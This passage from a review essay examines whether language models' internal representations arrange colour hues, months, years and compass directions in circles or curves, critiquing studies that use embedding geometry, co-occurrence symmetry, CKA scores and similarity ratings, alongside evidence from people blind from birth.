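They describe proportional distances as only "weakly plausible" for colours. The same embedding model did much better on the days of the year ("1st January" to "31st December"), where the correlation between the two distances was 0.97, so the method can detect a good fit.

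One possible reason for the poorer fit is the choice of circle. The hue angles apparently come from the survey's hex codes, which would make them screen hues. On the usual screen colour wheel, red is at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120° and blue at 240°, so yellow and green are 60° apart and green and blue 120°. In CIELAB the same gaps are 33° and 170°. Embeddings that followed perceived hue exactly would fit the screen wheel only roughly. (The paper's own list of angles puts blue at 60° and yellow at 120°, which matches neither system and is probably a slip.)

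Colour words may also distort the spacing between hues. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes models that take images as well as text. Their embeddings of 100 evenly spaced hues formed a closed loop, but the hues that people call "green" lay close together. If language has this effect on models that process images, it could easily affect text-only models in the same way.

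The estimates are also fragile. A single false link across the middle of a loop makes distant hues look close, and Modell and colleagues say researchers often have to remove such links by hand. They generally found proportional distances only after reducing the text embeddings to their first few principal components. The other components often had clear structure too, which they attribute to the fact that similarity in meaning is much richer than a single angle. This extra structure may partly explain why Loyola and colleagues found in 2026 that alignment with CIELAB stayed between about 0 and 0.2 in the hidden states of several language models.

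The choice of distance matters for the years of the twentieth century. The embeddings were hidden states from layer 7 of the smallest version of GPT-2. The researchers isolated the part related to years with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.97, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. Modell and colleagues therefore replaced the ordinary distance between years with the difference in log(2019 − year), using 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year. The correlation between distances rose to 0.99.

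A model trained on recent text would plausibly separate recent years more finely. But a researcher who can adjust the spacing after seeing the curve can make any curve fit, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. A simple formula does leave less room for adjustment than a free choice would. The colour analysis used the same circle from the start, which makes it a fairer test, though the result is less impressive.

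### Colour codes in Llama's hidden states

In *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, gives a hue–saturation–lightness manifold as an example of how networks mirror the structure of the world. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes smooth surfaces organised by all three properties, but its examples of these surfaces come from image models.

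In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined hidden states at layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They found colours on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue forming a circle and lightness as a second dimension. Moving a hidden state along this surface changed which colour name the model predicted. The researchers also took the directions found by a sparse autoencoder and grouped those that were active together. One group corresponded to colours, although the grouping method used no colour labels.

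However, the inputs behind the bowl were about 900 hex codes, not colour words. Each prompt gave a hex code and ended with "is for the color", and the researchers took the hidden state at the last token, where Llama was about to name the colour. A hex code already contains the colour's coordinates. The code for screen red, ff0000, means full red, no green and no blue. If Llama decoded the code into three numbers, its hidden states would contain a copy of the RGB cube. The cube's hues form a ring around the diagonal from black to white, and lightness increases along that diagonal. The hidden states would therefore contain both hue and lightness even if Llama used nothing it had learned about how people use the words "red" and "orange".

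Llama still had to learn from text how the codes work, and copying the cube wouldn't by itself produce the bowl's curvature. So the result is good evidence that a language model can organise colours internally by hue and lightness. But it doesn't show that the colour words themselves are arranged this way. Modell and colleagues' loop does show this, if it isn't the product of compound names.

### Symmetry in how often words appear together

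The theorem assumes that the similarity of two embeddings depends on the distance between the things they stand for, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on text should have this property. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation and proves it for fixed word vectors.

They start with a table that has a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. The entry for words i and j is

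M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)],

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words near each other. The entry is 0 if they appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, positive if they do so more often, and always between −2 and 2. It is close to pointwise mutual information, the measure behind the co-occurrence vectors in the 2021 colour study. For words that appear together twice as often as chance predicts, for instance, M is 0.67 and the mutual information is 0.69.

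Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that systems such as word2vec, which learn fixed word vectors from neighbouring words, approximately extract the strongest patterns in this table. These patterns are the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns one number to each word, and multiplying this list of numbers by the table only rescales it. The scaling factor is called the eigenvalue. A word's coordinate along each pattern is its number in that pattern times the square root of the eigenvalue's size, so patterns with large eigenvalues spread the words out most. If word vectors have too few dimensions to hold every pattern, they keep the strongest ones.

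Karkada and colleagues then assume that for some sets of words, the entry depends only on how far apart the words' meanings are. For example, January and March would have the same entry as June and August, because both pairs are two months apart. This property is called translation symmetry, because moving both words along by the same amount leaves the entry unchanged. On a closed cycle, each row of the table is then the row above shifted one place along, with the last entry moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant.

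#### Four directions as an illustration

A table for north, east, south and west shows what follows from this. The numbers here are invented for illustration and don't come from text. Let each direction have the value 1 with itself, a with its neighbours and b with its opposite:

| | N | E | S | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1 | a | b | a |
| E | a | 1 | a | b |
| S | b | a | 1 | a |
| W | a | b | a | 1 |

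Take the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts north with south. Multiplying it by the row for north gives 1 − b, by the row for east a − a = 0, by the row for south b − 1, and by the row for west 0 again. The result is 1 − b times the original pattern, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 − b. The other three work in the same way:

| Pattern | N, E, S, W | Eigenvalue | a = 0.5, b = 0.2 | a = 0.2, b = 0.5 |
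|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 2a + b | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| North against south | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 − b | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| East against west | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 − b | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| North and south against east and west | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 − 2a + b | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The constant pattern gives every direction the same coordinate, so it doesn't affect the distances between them. The north–south and east–west patterns are the cosine and sine of the compass angle measured from north. They always have equal eigenvalues, so plotting one against the other puts the four directions on a circle.

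When a is 0.5 and b is 0.2, neighbouring directions appear together more often than opposites, and the circle is the strongest feature after the constant. It accounts for 89% of the remaining variation (1.6 of 1.8). The squared distance between two embeddings is 2 minus twice their entry in the table, so neighbours are 1 apart and opposites 1.26.

When a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the leading pattern puts north and south together at one end and east and west at the other. Its eigenvalue is 1.1, against 0.5 for each of the two patterns that make up the circle. Opposites are now closer together than neighbours, at distances of 1 and 1.26. The table is just as symmetrical as before, so symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that a circle dominates. In this example, the circle leads only if b is smaller than a.

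#### Longer cycles

The same calculation works for any number n of evenly spaced words. Let c(m) be the entry for two words m steps apart, and let θ be a word's angle on the cycle. For a wave cos kθ that rises and falls k times on the way round, multiplying by the word's row gives

Σ c(m) cos k(θ + 2πm/n) = cos kθ × Σ c(m) cos(2πkm/n) − sin kθ × Σ c(m) sin(2πkm/n),

where each sum runs once round the cycle. The last sum is zero because m steps forward and m steps back have the same entry but opposite sines. So cos kθ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue Σ c(m) cos(2πkm/n), and the same argument applies to sin kθ.

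The waves with k = 1 form a circle, and those with k = 2 bend it out of its plane. This is why a loop of months can look like a flat circle in two dimensions and like a saddle-shaped crisp in three. How strong each wave is depends on how co-occurrence changes with distance. If it falls off exponentially, and the cycle has many words, the squared size of the k-th wave is proportional to

2σ / (1 + σ²π²k²),

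where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off. This always shrinks as k grows, so the circle is the strongest wave and the bends get progressively weaker.

These word vectors also satisfy Modell and colleagues' hypothesis about similarity. With enough dimensions and no negative eigenvalues, the inner product of two word vectors equals the table's entry for those two words, which depends only on distance.

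In real tables, about half of the eigenvalues are negative. Karkada and colleagues extend the theory to these tables by using the size of each eigenvalue and ignoring its sign, which requires them to assume that the positive and negative parts of the table each have the symmetry. The sign can affect which pattern leads. If the four directions were the whole vocabulary and each had the value 0 with itself instead of 1, then with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 the circle's eigenvalues would be −0.2 and the last pattern's would be −0.8. The last pattern would then come ahead of the circle, even though neighbours still appeared together more often than opposites.

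### Months, years and states

Karkada and colleagues measured co-occurrence among the 25,000 most common words in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, about 2.7 billion words of text. The entry for a pair of months depended almost entirely on the interval between them, and fell as the interval grew, roughly as the exponential formula predicts. The main exception was the entry for a month with itself. They argue that this makes little difference, because adding the same amount to each word's entry with itself raises every eigenvalue equally and leaves the patterns in the same order.

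The word vectors for the months formed a circle in calendar order. The researchers left out "May" when they calculated the principal components because it is also a verb. In the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion weights, "May" stayed out of place at every layer when it appeared alone. When the prompt read "The month of the year is May", the word moved towards its place on the circle through the layers.

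Years do not form a cycle, so the theory predicts an open curve with slightly different waves. The word vectors for the years from 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves closely. The curves had small kinks around the two world wars, because the many articles about those years set them apart from other years. This suggests that the geometry keeps its overall shape, with some distortion, when the symmetry is moderately broken.

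Karkada and colleagues also examined the 48 contiguous US states, which are unevenly spaced in two dimensions. If co-occurrence depends on geographical distance, the strongest patterns should change gradually across the map. They did so in the word vectors, in a text-embedding model called EmbeddingGemma, and in Gemma 2 2B, with one exception. The strongest pattern in Gemma 2 2B separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia and New York, from the rest. The researchers left it out of their comparison because it reflected how the model splits text. The form of the names therefore had a larger effect than geography in that model, which is another reason to worry about compound colour names.

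For word vectors, the link between counts and geometry is a mathematical result, and the Wikipedia measurements show that its assumptions hold well for months and years. For Gemma, the evidence is that the observed shapes match the predicted ones. Nobody trained a version of Gemma on altered text to see whether its circle changed. Still, the theory predicted particular curves, not just a loop, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

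### Removing the pairs of months

Karkada and colleagues removed the information about pairs of months, and the months still formed a circle. The circle therefore doesn't depend on neighbouring months often appearing together, as in "between June and July".

Their abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but in the main experiment they left the text alone and set the table entry for every pair of months to 0, as though months appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts. Changing the table is milder in one respect, because deleting a sentence about skiing in December and January would also have removed evidence linking each month with skiing.

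With 1,000-dimensional vectors, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between them were close to those the researchers had erased. This happened because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". To represent these links, a model has to place each month near its seasonal words, which also places it near the months that share them.

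The circle depends on limiting the number of dimensions. If the vectors had enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, and the table had no negative eigenvalues, the vectors would also reproduce the zeros and the circle would disappear. With only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the vectors keep just the strongest patterns, and the seasonal pattern is strong because so many words contribute to it.

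Karkada and colleagues make this precise by supposing that each word i is most common at some time of year tᵢ:

P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where this g, unrelated to the earlier one, is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is given, averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of two words depend only on the gap between their peak times. The symmetry then follows from the assumption that text has a season. The eigenvalue of the seasonal pattern grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while erasing the months affects only 144 entries. In a large enough seasonal vocabulary, the change has hardly any effect.

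In a further test, the researchers used the table to build vectors for only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the pairs of months still erased. The months again came out in the right order. When the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the order disappeared. Adding more seasonal words improved the reconstruction more than adding words chosen at random.

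### Whether hue and compass words follow the same pattern

Karkada and colleagues give the colour wheel as an example of a closed cycle, and mention hue again when they discuss what else their theory might explain. But their experiments concern time and geography, and they did not test hue or compass words. They say that applying the theory to colour assumes that simple text statistics produce that geometry too.

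The explanation extends to hue if we replace the time of year with the colours of whatever a passage describes. A description of a sunset makes "red", "orange" and "pink" more likely, and a description of the sea does the same for "blue", "green" and "turquoise". Words such as "lemon", "moss" and "sky" could indicate hue as "ski" and "beach" indicate the time of year. The loop would then not depend on people listing similar colours together. This fits the 2021 finding that fixed word vectors weakly matched the perceptual geometry of colour.

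The pattern may also be less regular for colours than for months. Writers put "red" and "green" together when they discuss traffic lights or Christmas, and "blue" and "yellow" when they describe a flag, though neither pair is close in hue. Hue words also divide the circle unevenly, since "green" covers far more of it than "orange". One simple test would be to measure how often hue words co-occur and check whether this depends mainly on the angle between them. Another would be to erase the co-occurrence entries for pairs of colours and see whether the loop remains.

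Compass words seem even less likely to behave like months, because "north and south" and "east and west" are stock phrases, unlike "June and December". Karkada and colleagues' counting method also gives such phrases a lot of weight. It counts pairs of words up to 16 places apart, with weights falling from 16 for adjacent words to 1 for the most distant, so the two directions in "north and south" get a weight of 15. If these phrases are common enough, b will be larger than a, and the strongest contrast among the four directions will be north and south against east and west.

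Other words could bring either neighbouring or opposite directions closer together. The name of a town in the northeast of a country appears with both "north" and "east", which favours neighbours. But "pole", "hemisphere" and "latitude" appear with "north" and "south", and "longitude" appears with "east" and "west", which favours opposites. I can't tell from my four-word example which influence is stronger, but counting these words in Wikipedia could show whether a or b is larger.

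Even if opposites appear together more often, the circle may still be present. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the circle's two patterns still have eigenvalues of 0.5, and a linear probe could recover every direction from them. But a plot of the first two principal components would not show the circle, and in RSA "north" would be closer to "south" than to "east".

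## How closely newer models match human colour similarity

Newer language models can rate how similar two colours are on a numerical scale, as people do in psychology experiments. GPT-4's ratings agree closely with people's. But in the smaller models whose hidden states researchers can examine, distances between colour descriptions agree only weakly with distances in CIELAB.

### Similarity ratings from GPT models

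Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours from a 1954 experiment. Each of the 14 colours was a light of a single wavelength, which the researchers converted into a hex code. Each prompt gave three pairs with human ratings as examples, followed by a new pair. The researchers averaged ten answers for each pair. GPT-4's averages correlated with people's ratings at 0.89, and the correlations for the other two models were also above 0.6. A map of the colours based on GPT-4's ratings, with nine extra colours to fill the gaps, showed the colour wheel.

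The models may not have needed to know much about colour to do this, because a hex code contains the colour's RGB coordinates. The colours in the prompt's three example pairs are about 68, 204 and 402 units apart in RGB, with ratings of 0.76, 0.45 and 0.02. The formula 0.91 − 0.0022 × distance reproduces all three ratings to within about 0.01. A model could infer this rule from the examples and apply it to the other pairs. The correlation of 0.89 is hard to interpret without knowing how well such a rule would score.

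The models might also have seen the 1954 ratings in training. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 reached 0.92 on musical pitch similarity ratings that the researchers collected themselves.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text. Its lead over the average of the other two models was 0.15 for colour, and 0.16 for both pitch and taste. If the images had taught it about colour, it should have improved most on colour, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute the improvement to richer training on text.

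Asking for colour names in two languages gave better evidence that word use affects the answers. Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). Given the hex codes of the 330 Munsell chips and a list of 15 Russian names, GPT-4 most often chose *siniy* for 18 chips and *goluboy* for 33. For Russian speakers the numbers were 29 and 26. The codes were the same in both languages, so arithmetic on the codes can't explain why GPT-4 divided the chips differently in Russian and English. In English, GPT-4 still agreed with speakers less than separate groups of speakers agreed with each other. It scored 0.59, compared with about 0.74 between the groups, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. GPT-4 called 46 chips turquoise, while English speakers called only 15 turquoise.

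### Matching colours without their labels

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) compared simple formulas with GPT models in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They used 93 colours, which make 4,278 pairs. The human ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from hex codes, this time without examples in the prompt.

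Ordinary RSA gave a correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4 and typical viewers, not much higher than the 0.71 for CIELAB distance, which involves no training on text. A correlation can also be high when two structures agree only on broad categories. A model that separated reds from blues but jumbled the shades within each group would still get most comparisons right. Kawakita and colleagues cite a case where two structures correlated at 0.95 but individual items did not correspond at all.

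They therefore removed the labels and tried to work out which colour was which from the ratings alone. For example, suppose people rate the difference between red and orange as 1, between orange and blue as 5, and between red and blue as 6. A model rates the differences between three unlabelled colours as 1 for X and Z, 5 for X and Y, and 6 for Y and Z. X and Z must then be red and orange in some order, and Y and Z must be red and blue. Z is in both pairs, so it is red, which makes X orange and Y blue.

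With 93 colours and ratings that never agree exactly, a computer has to search for the best overall pairing. Kawakita and colleagues used Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which works as follows:

1. Put each set of ratings into a table of differences, D for people and D′ for the model, and scale both tables to run from 0 to 1.
2. Start from a random plan Γ, in which Γ(i, k) is the share of human colour i assigned to model colour k.
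3. Adjust the plan to reduce the mismatch, Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l), where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. The mismatch is large if two colours that people find similar go to two that the model finds different.
4. Repeat from 500 random starting plans, because the search can get stuck, and keep the plan with the smallest mismatch.
5. Restore the labels and count how many colours have their largest share assigned to themselves.

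The last figure is the matching rate. With typical viewers as the comparison, the results were:

| | Correlation | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Chance | – | 1.1% |

GPT-4's ratings were enough to identify 85 of the 93 colours. Human colour similarity is irregular enough that the relations between colours can identify almost every colour on their own, at least when we know that the two sets contain the same colours. This makes it less of a problem here that one structure can fit many targets.

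The test is strict because a match has to come from the relations alone. But a failure is harder to interpret than a success. A perfect ring of eight compass points can be paired with an identical ring in sixteen equally good ways. If the computer picked one of these at random, it would pair only one point in eight correctly on average, which is no better than chance. Near-symmetries in colour could cause similar failures.

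Unlike a rank correlation, the method also depends on the sizes of the differences. People and GPT-4 gave ratings on the same scale, with the same verbal descriptions and a maximum of 7, but CIELAB distances have no such limit. The researchers calculated these distances with CIEDE2000, a later formula that corrects some of CIELAB's unevenness. If they had made the distances level off before the comparison, CIELAB might have matched many more colours, so the 4.3% doesn't show that CIELAB is a hopeless model of human similarity. GPT-4's success still shows that it wasn't simply reporting RGB or CIELAB distances.

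GPT-3.5 worked from text only, so it is more relevant than GPT-4 to what a model can learn from text. It matched only 11 colours, but its wrong matches tended to be similar colours, unlike CIELAB's. The two models differ in size, amount of training data and access to images, so the experiment can't show which of these explains the difference in their results. A version of GPT-4 given colour patches did slightly worse than the one given hex codes.

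The ratings of colour-blind viewers matched those of typical viewers for only 7.5% of colours, and matched GPT-4's for only 1.1%. The correlations were again fairly high, between 0.57 and 0.67. GPT-4 therefore reproduced the similarities typical viewers see, and the differences between reds and greens that colour-blind people miss.

### What people blind from birth know

People blind from birth offer a more direct test of whether someone can learn colour similarity without seeing colours. In *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, Marmor (1978) asked students to rank all 36 pairs of nine colour names by similarity, using cards in print or braille. Sixteen students had been blind from birth or early infancy, sixteen had lost their sight later, and sixteen were sighted.

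Marmor used multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the distances fit the judgements as well as possible. All three groups produced a circle, roughly in the order red, orange, gold, yellow, green, turquoise, blue, purple and violet. The early-blind group reversed two neighbouring pairs, gold with yellow and purple with violet. Their map also fitted less well, accounting for 44% of the variation in their rankings, compared with 72% for the late-blind group and 79% for the sighted group. Among the early-blind students, this figure ranged from 83% for the one who agreed most with the group's map to 8% for the one who agreed least.

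The circle appeared both among the five participants who said they had used something like a rainbow or a colour wheel and among the ten who said they had not. This suggests that it did not come only from reciting the order of the rainbow. The participants had mostly learned about colour from conversation, for instance about rubies, sunsets, or which clothes would look right to sighted people.

Other studies agree only in part. In an earlier experiment by Roger Shepard and his colleague Cooper, the judgements of six adults blind from birth formed just two clusters, warm and cool. According to the abstract of *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), all the totally blind participants fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision. A later thesis, *How the Blind “See” Colour*, again found an approximate circle, and a sensible grouping of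 less basic colour names. So the order of the hues can be learned from language, but the finer relations less reliably. BERT's embeddings showed a similar pattern in 2021, with the broad groups roughly right but the order within them inconsistent.

Red–green colour blindness helps distinguish what people learn about colour from words and what they learn by looking. In the 1992 study, colour-blind people produced the normal colour circle when they ranked colour names, but the circle collapsed along the red–green direction when they ranked coloured cards. The thesis reports that this direction returned when the cards had the colour names printed on them.

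People also learn associations from language. Many people blind from birth link red with heat and blue with cold, and van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan, in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, argue that statistics of word use contain these links. But people don't always use what they have learned. In a study described in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but did not use colour to sort them into groups.

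This evidence makes it more plausible that a text-only model could learn the hue circle, but it doesn't show that any model has. Blind people have bodies and can talk to sighted people, for example to ask whether two garments match, while a model in training only receives text.

### Alignment with CIELAB, layer by layer

A 2026 study by Loyola and colleagues examined models' hidden states for colour descriptions, rather than ratings of colour codes like those collected from the GPT models. Its main data came from a colour-naming study in ten languages, with descriptions such as "dark green" and "dull teal". It also used 122 Munsell chips and more fanciful names in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night". Five of the six models were text-only, while the sixth, PaliGemma 2, also takes images.

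The researchers averaged the hidden states of each description's tokens into one embedding at every layer. They converted each distance d between embeddings into a similarity, exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the median distance, and did the same with CIELAB distances. They then compared the two tables of similarities with CKA.

The table gives their results for the text-only models in English. The first three columns of numbers are averages over random samples of 122 descriptions. The last two are peak scores for descriptions with and without a basic colour term such as "red" or "green".

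| Model | Peak | Peak layer | Final layer | Basic term | No basic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | 4.4 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Similarity tables for the same colours in different languages agreed better with one another than with CIELAB. This agreement averaged 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0, depending on the model, and 0.29 to 0.56 at the final layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a partly universal geometry of colour language, but not the geometry of colour perception. They suggest that perceptual structure appears in early and middle layers, then fades as processing shifts towards predicting the next word.

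#### Peaks before any processing

In three of the five text-only models, alignment was highest at layer 0, where the model looks up a fixed vector for each token before processing the context. At this layer, the embedding of "dark green" is just the average of the vectors for "dark" and "green" (if each is a single token). Later layers in these models did not improve the match with CIELAB, so there is no peak in the middle layers to explain.

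In 2021, fastText was found to do almost as well as BERT, and *The Shades of Meaning*, a Stanford student project by Xu and Chung, reports a similar result for newer models. Xu and Chung fitted linear probes to predict the RGB values of about 2,000 named colours. The fixed word vectors of GloVe, an older system, explained 60% of the variation in held-out colours. The final hidden states of Mistral 7B also explained 60% when the names appeared in sentences, and those of Llama 3 8B explained 55%. Only the much larger Llama 3 70B beat GloVe. So text-only models still have plenty of colour information in their final layers, even though the overall pattern of colour similarities there looks little like CIELAB.

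#### How much shared words could explain

Descriptions that share a word, such as "dark green" and "light green", tend to be close in colour, so spelling alone could raise the alignment score.

Suppose a model is given many descriptions of each of eight hues, evenly spaced on a circle. It gives all descriptions of the same hue the same embedding, but places the eight hues at equal distances from one another, so "red" is no closer to "orange" than to "green". I calculated CKA for this case with the same kind of similarity that Loyola and colleagues used, and got about 0.60, which is higher than any score in the table.

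This shows that the 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions with a basic colour term may come largely from repeated words, although real descriptions are messier, so it doesn't give a baseline for the study's data. Repeated words would also explain why other descriptions score so much lower, since names like "shark skin" and "dull teal" share fewer words. Loyola and colleagues think basic terms help because they evoke standard colour categories. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give every token a random vector, average the vectors for each description and calculate the same score. The study's shuffled controls can't separate them, because shuffling also breaks the link between shared words and similar colours.

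#### Agreement across languages

The higher scores between languages are also less impressive than they look, because the bias that Murphy and colleagues found in uncorrected CKA is strongest when both tables come from high-dimensional data. A comparison of two languages has thousands of dimensions on both sides, while CIELAB has only three.

Eight of the ten languages had fewer than 450 descriptions, so most pairs of languages can have shared only a few hundred colours. If two languages shared 200 colours and their embeddings were random vectors spread evenly over 100 directions, Murphy and colleagues' formula would give an expected score of about 0.33 between the languages, but only 0.07 between either language and CIELAB. The formula is for linear CKA, so it is only a rough guide. Still, it shows that we should expect higher scores between languages than with CIELAB, even if the languages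 share no colour structure. Loyola and colleagues describe shuffled baselines for the comparison with CIELAB, but not for the comparison between languages.

Shared categories could raise the agreement further. If English speakers call a set of chips "green" and Spanish speakers call the same chips "verde", the two tables will group those chips together whether or not the model places green near blue in either language. These scores are weak evidence that the models have a colour geometry common to several languages, though they may well have one.

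The same bias affects another of their findings. They measured how many directions the hidden states spread over at each layer, and found that layers with more directions scored higher, with correlations mostly between 0.76 and 0.99. They infer that compression makes later layers lose colour structure. But with 122 items, random vectors would score about 0.04 against CIELAB if spread over 10 directions, and about 0.15 if spread over 3,000. Chance would therefore produce some of this correlation, and more of it in smaller samples. The smallest dataset in the study, the 122 Munsell chips, gave the highest correlation for all six models.

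But chance can't account for the peaks. In larger samples of up to 1,000 descriptions, where random vectors would score about 0.05, the peaks were still between 0.19 and 0.22.

#### Whether alignment predicts performance

Loyola and colleagues also trained linear probes on six simple colour tasks. One was telling warm colours from cool ones, where guessing would score 50%. The probes scored 96.7% at layer 6 of Mistral, 95.0% at layer 4 of Llama and 90.8% at layer 2 of Qwen. The paper describes these as the layers where alignment with CIELAB peaks, but in its tables the peak is at layer 0 for all three models. A probe could also succeed by learning which colour words are warm.

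The strongest support for a link is a correlation of 0.70 between alignment and warm–cool accuracy across Llama's layers. Its p-value of 0.035 implies that the calculation used only about nine layers. It is one of 120 correlations, 15 of which (12.5%) were significant. About six would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and neighbouring layers resemble each other, which makes chance correlations more common. The relationship may be real in some models and tasks, but the study doesn't establish that alignment with CIELAB generally predicts how well a layer supports colour tasks.

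#### Averaging over tokens

Some of the weakness may come from averaging hidden states to build the embeddings. These models read from left to right, so in "dull teal" the hidden state of "dull" can't contain anything about "teal", yet averaging gives both words equal weight. Only the last token can reflect the whole description. Using it alone raised the peak from 0.21 to 0.24 in Llama and from 0.19 to 0.23 in Qwen, but cut it to below 0.04 in Mistral and the smaller Gemma model. Averaging is therefore safer, but not necessarily the best way to extract colour information.

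CIELAB is also an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. In Kawakita and colleagues' data, CIELAB distances correlated with typical viewers' ratings at only 0.71, so a model whose hidden states matched those ratings perfectly would still not score perfectly against CIELAB. *Color Me Correctly* (Tsai, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) found that CIELAB fitted the embeddings of eleven basic colour words better than other colour spaces did, although these embeddings came from the text encoder of an image generator. CIELAB may be the best standard space available, but comparing models with human ratings would answer the question more directly.

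### How a clear hue loop can have a low alignment score

Modell and colleagues found colour names arranged in a loop, while Loyola and colleagues found alignment of only about 0.2. Both findings could be true of the same embeddings.

Suppose a model's embeddings vary equally along 50 independent directions, two of which form a perfect hue circle and 48 of which have nothing to do with hue. Linear CKA between the embeddings and the hue circle is then 2/√(2 × 50) = 0.20. If the two hue directions varied very slightly more than the rest, they would be the first two principal components, and a plot of them would show a perfect circle. A linear probe would also recover every hue. The score would be low only because hue accounts for a small share of the differences between the embeddings.

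The two studies also measured different properties of the geometry. A loop requires only that the hues be in the right order, whereas CKA compares the sizes of all the similarities. Modell and colleagues found only a loose fit between distances, even along their loop. CIELAB also includes lightness and strength of colour, which their filter had largely removed.

Their filtered names, placed in sentences about colour, were also easier. Loyola and colleagues used free descriptions with no surrounding sentence, and "shark skin" by itself gives a model little indication that it names a colour. Gemma 2 2B similarly misplaced "May" among the months when the word appeared alone.

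The kind of model matters too. The loop came from a text-embedding model, whereas Llama and the others predict the next word. Near the output, their hidden states have to encode which words could follow "dark green", and those words may have little to do with the colour, so low alignment at the final layer is unsurprising.

We can't tell which of these differences matters most, because the studies changed all of them at once. A researcher could answer much of this question by running the same single-word colour names, in the same sentences, through both kinds of model and measuring both the order of the colours around the loop and the CKA score.

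### A hue circle crowded around green

Models that process images can also have irregular hue circles. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* found the greens crowded together in the hue loops of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. For each of 100 hues spaced evenly around the screen colour wheel, the researchers averaged each model's embeddings of images of coloured shapes, taken before the language layers. The three models' similarity tables were nearly the same, with correlations of at least 0.93.

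Similarity fell steadily as the angle between two hues increased to about 90°, but it reached a minimum before the opposite hue and then rose again in places. Distance through the embedding space is therefore a poor guide to how far apart two distant hues are on the colour wheel, as in the bent loops that Modell and colleagues describe.

The paper describes the crowding as language warping the model's map of colour, but its conclusion leaves open whether the language part of the model causes this.

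The crowding of the greens may simply reflect human perception, because greens that are evenly spaced on the screen wheel look unusually similar to people. The 60° of the wheel centred on pure green, from yellowish green to bluish green, cover only about 20° of hue in CIELAB. A model that matched human perception perfectly would also appear to crowd the greens when compared with this wheel.

When researchers asked models which of several coloured squares was most similar to a target, similarity between embeddings predicted the models' confidence better than distance on the screen wheel did (correlations of 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66). CIELAB distance might have predicted it just as well, so this result leaves the question open. Repeating the experiment with hues evenly spaced in CIELAB would show how much of the crowding remains. If it persisted, a comparison with models trained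 on Russian could test the role of language. Russian divides the blues between two words, so those models might separate them more.

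## Compass directions in models' answers and in their activations

Questions about compass directions have right and wrong answers, so they can test both whether a model reproduces a structure and whether it can reason with it. A model that has learned that north is opposite south should be able to work out that a lake is to the north of someone standing on its south shore. Models released up to 2025 often got such questions wrong.

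### Changing where north points

In the grid worlds, GPT-3 had to learn a layout of directions from examples. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues instead described the layout in the prompt. They gave models the objects' locations as compass directions and asked for the coordinates.

Some prompts turned the axes, as in the rotated grid worlds, so that an object to the north might belong on the right instead of at the top. Wu and colleagues also swapped directions, such as north and south, and shuffled them at random. Turning the axes or swapping opposite directions keeps north opposite south, but most shuffles don't, because 16 of the 24 ways to assign four directions to up, right, down and left put north and south at right angles. A model could still look up each direction in the prompt, so it could score perfectly without knowing how directions relate.

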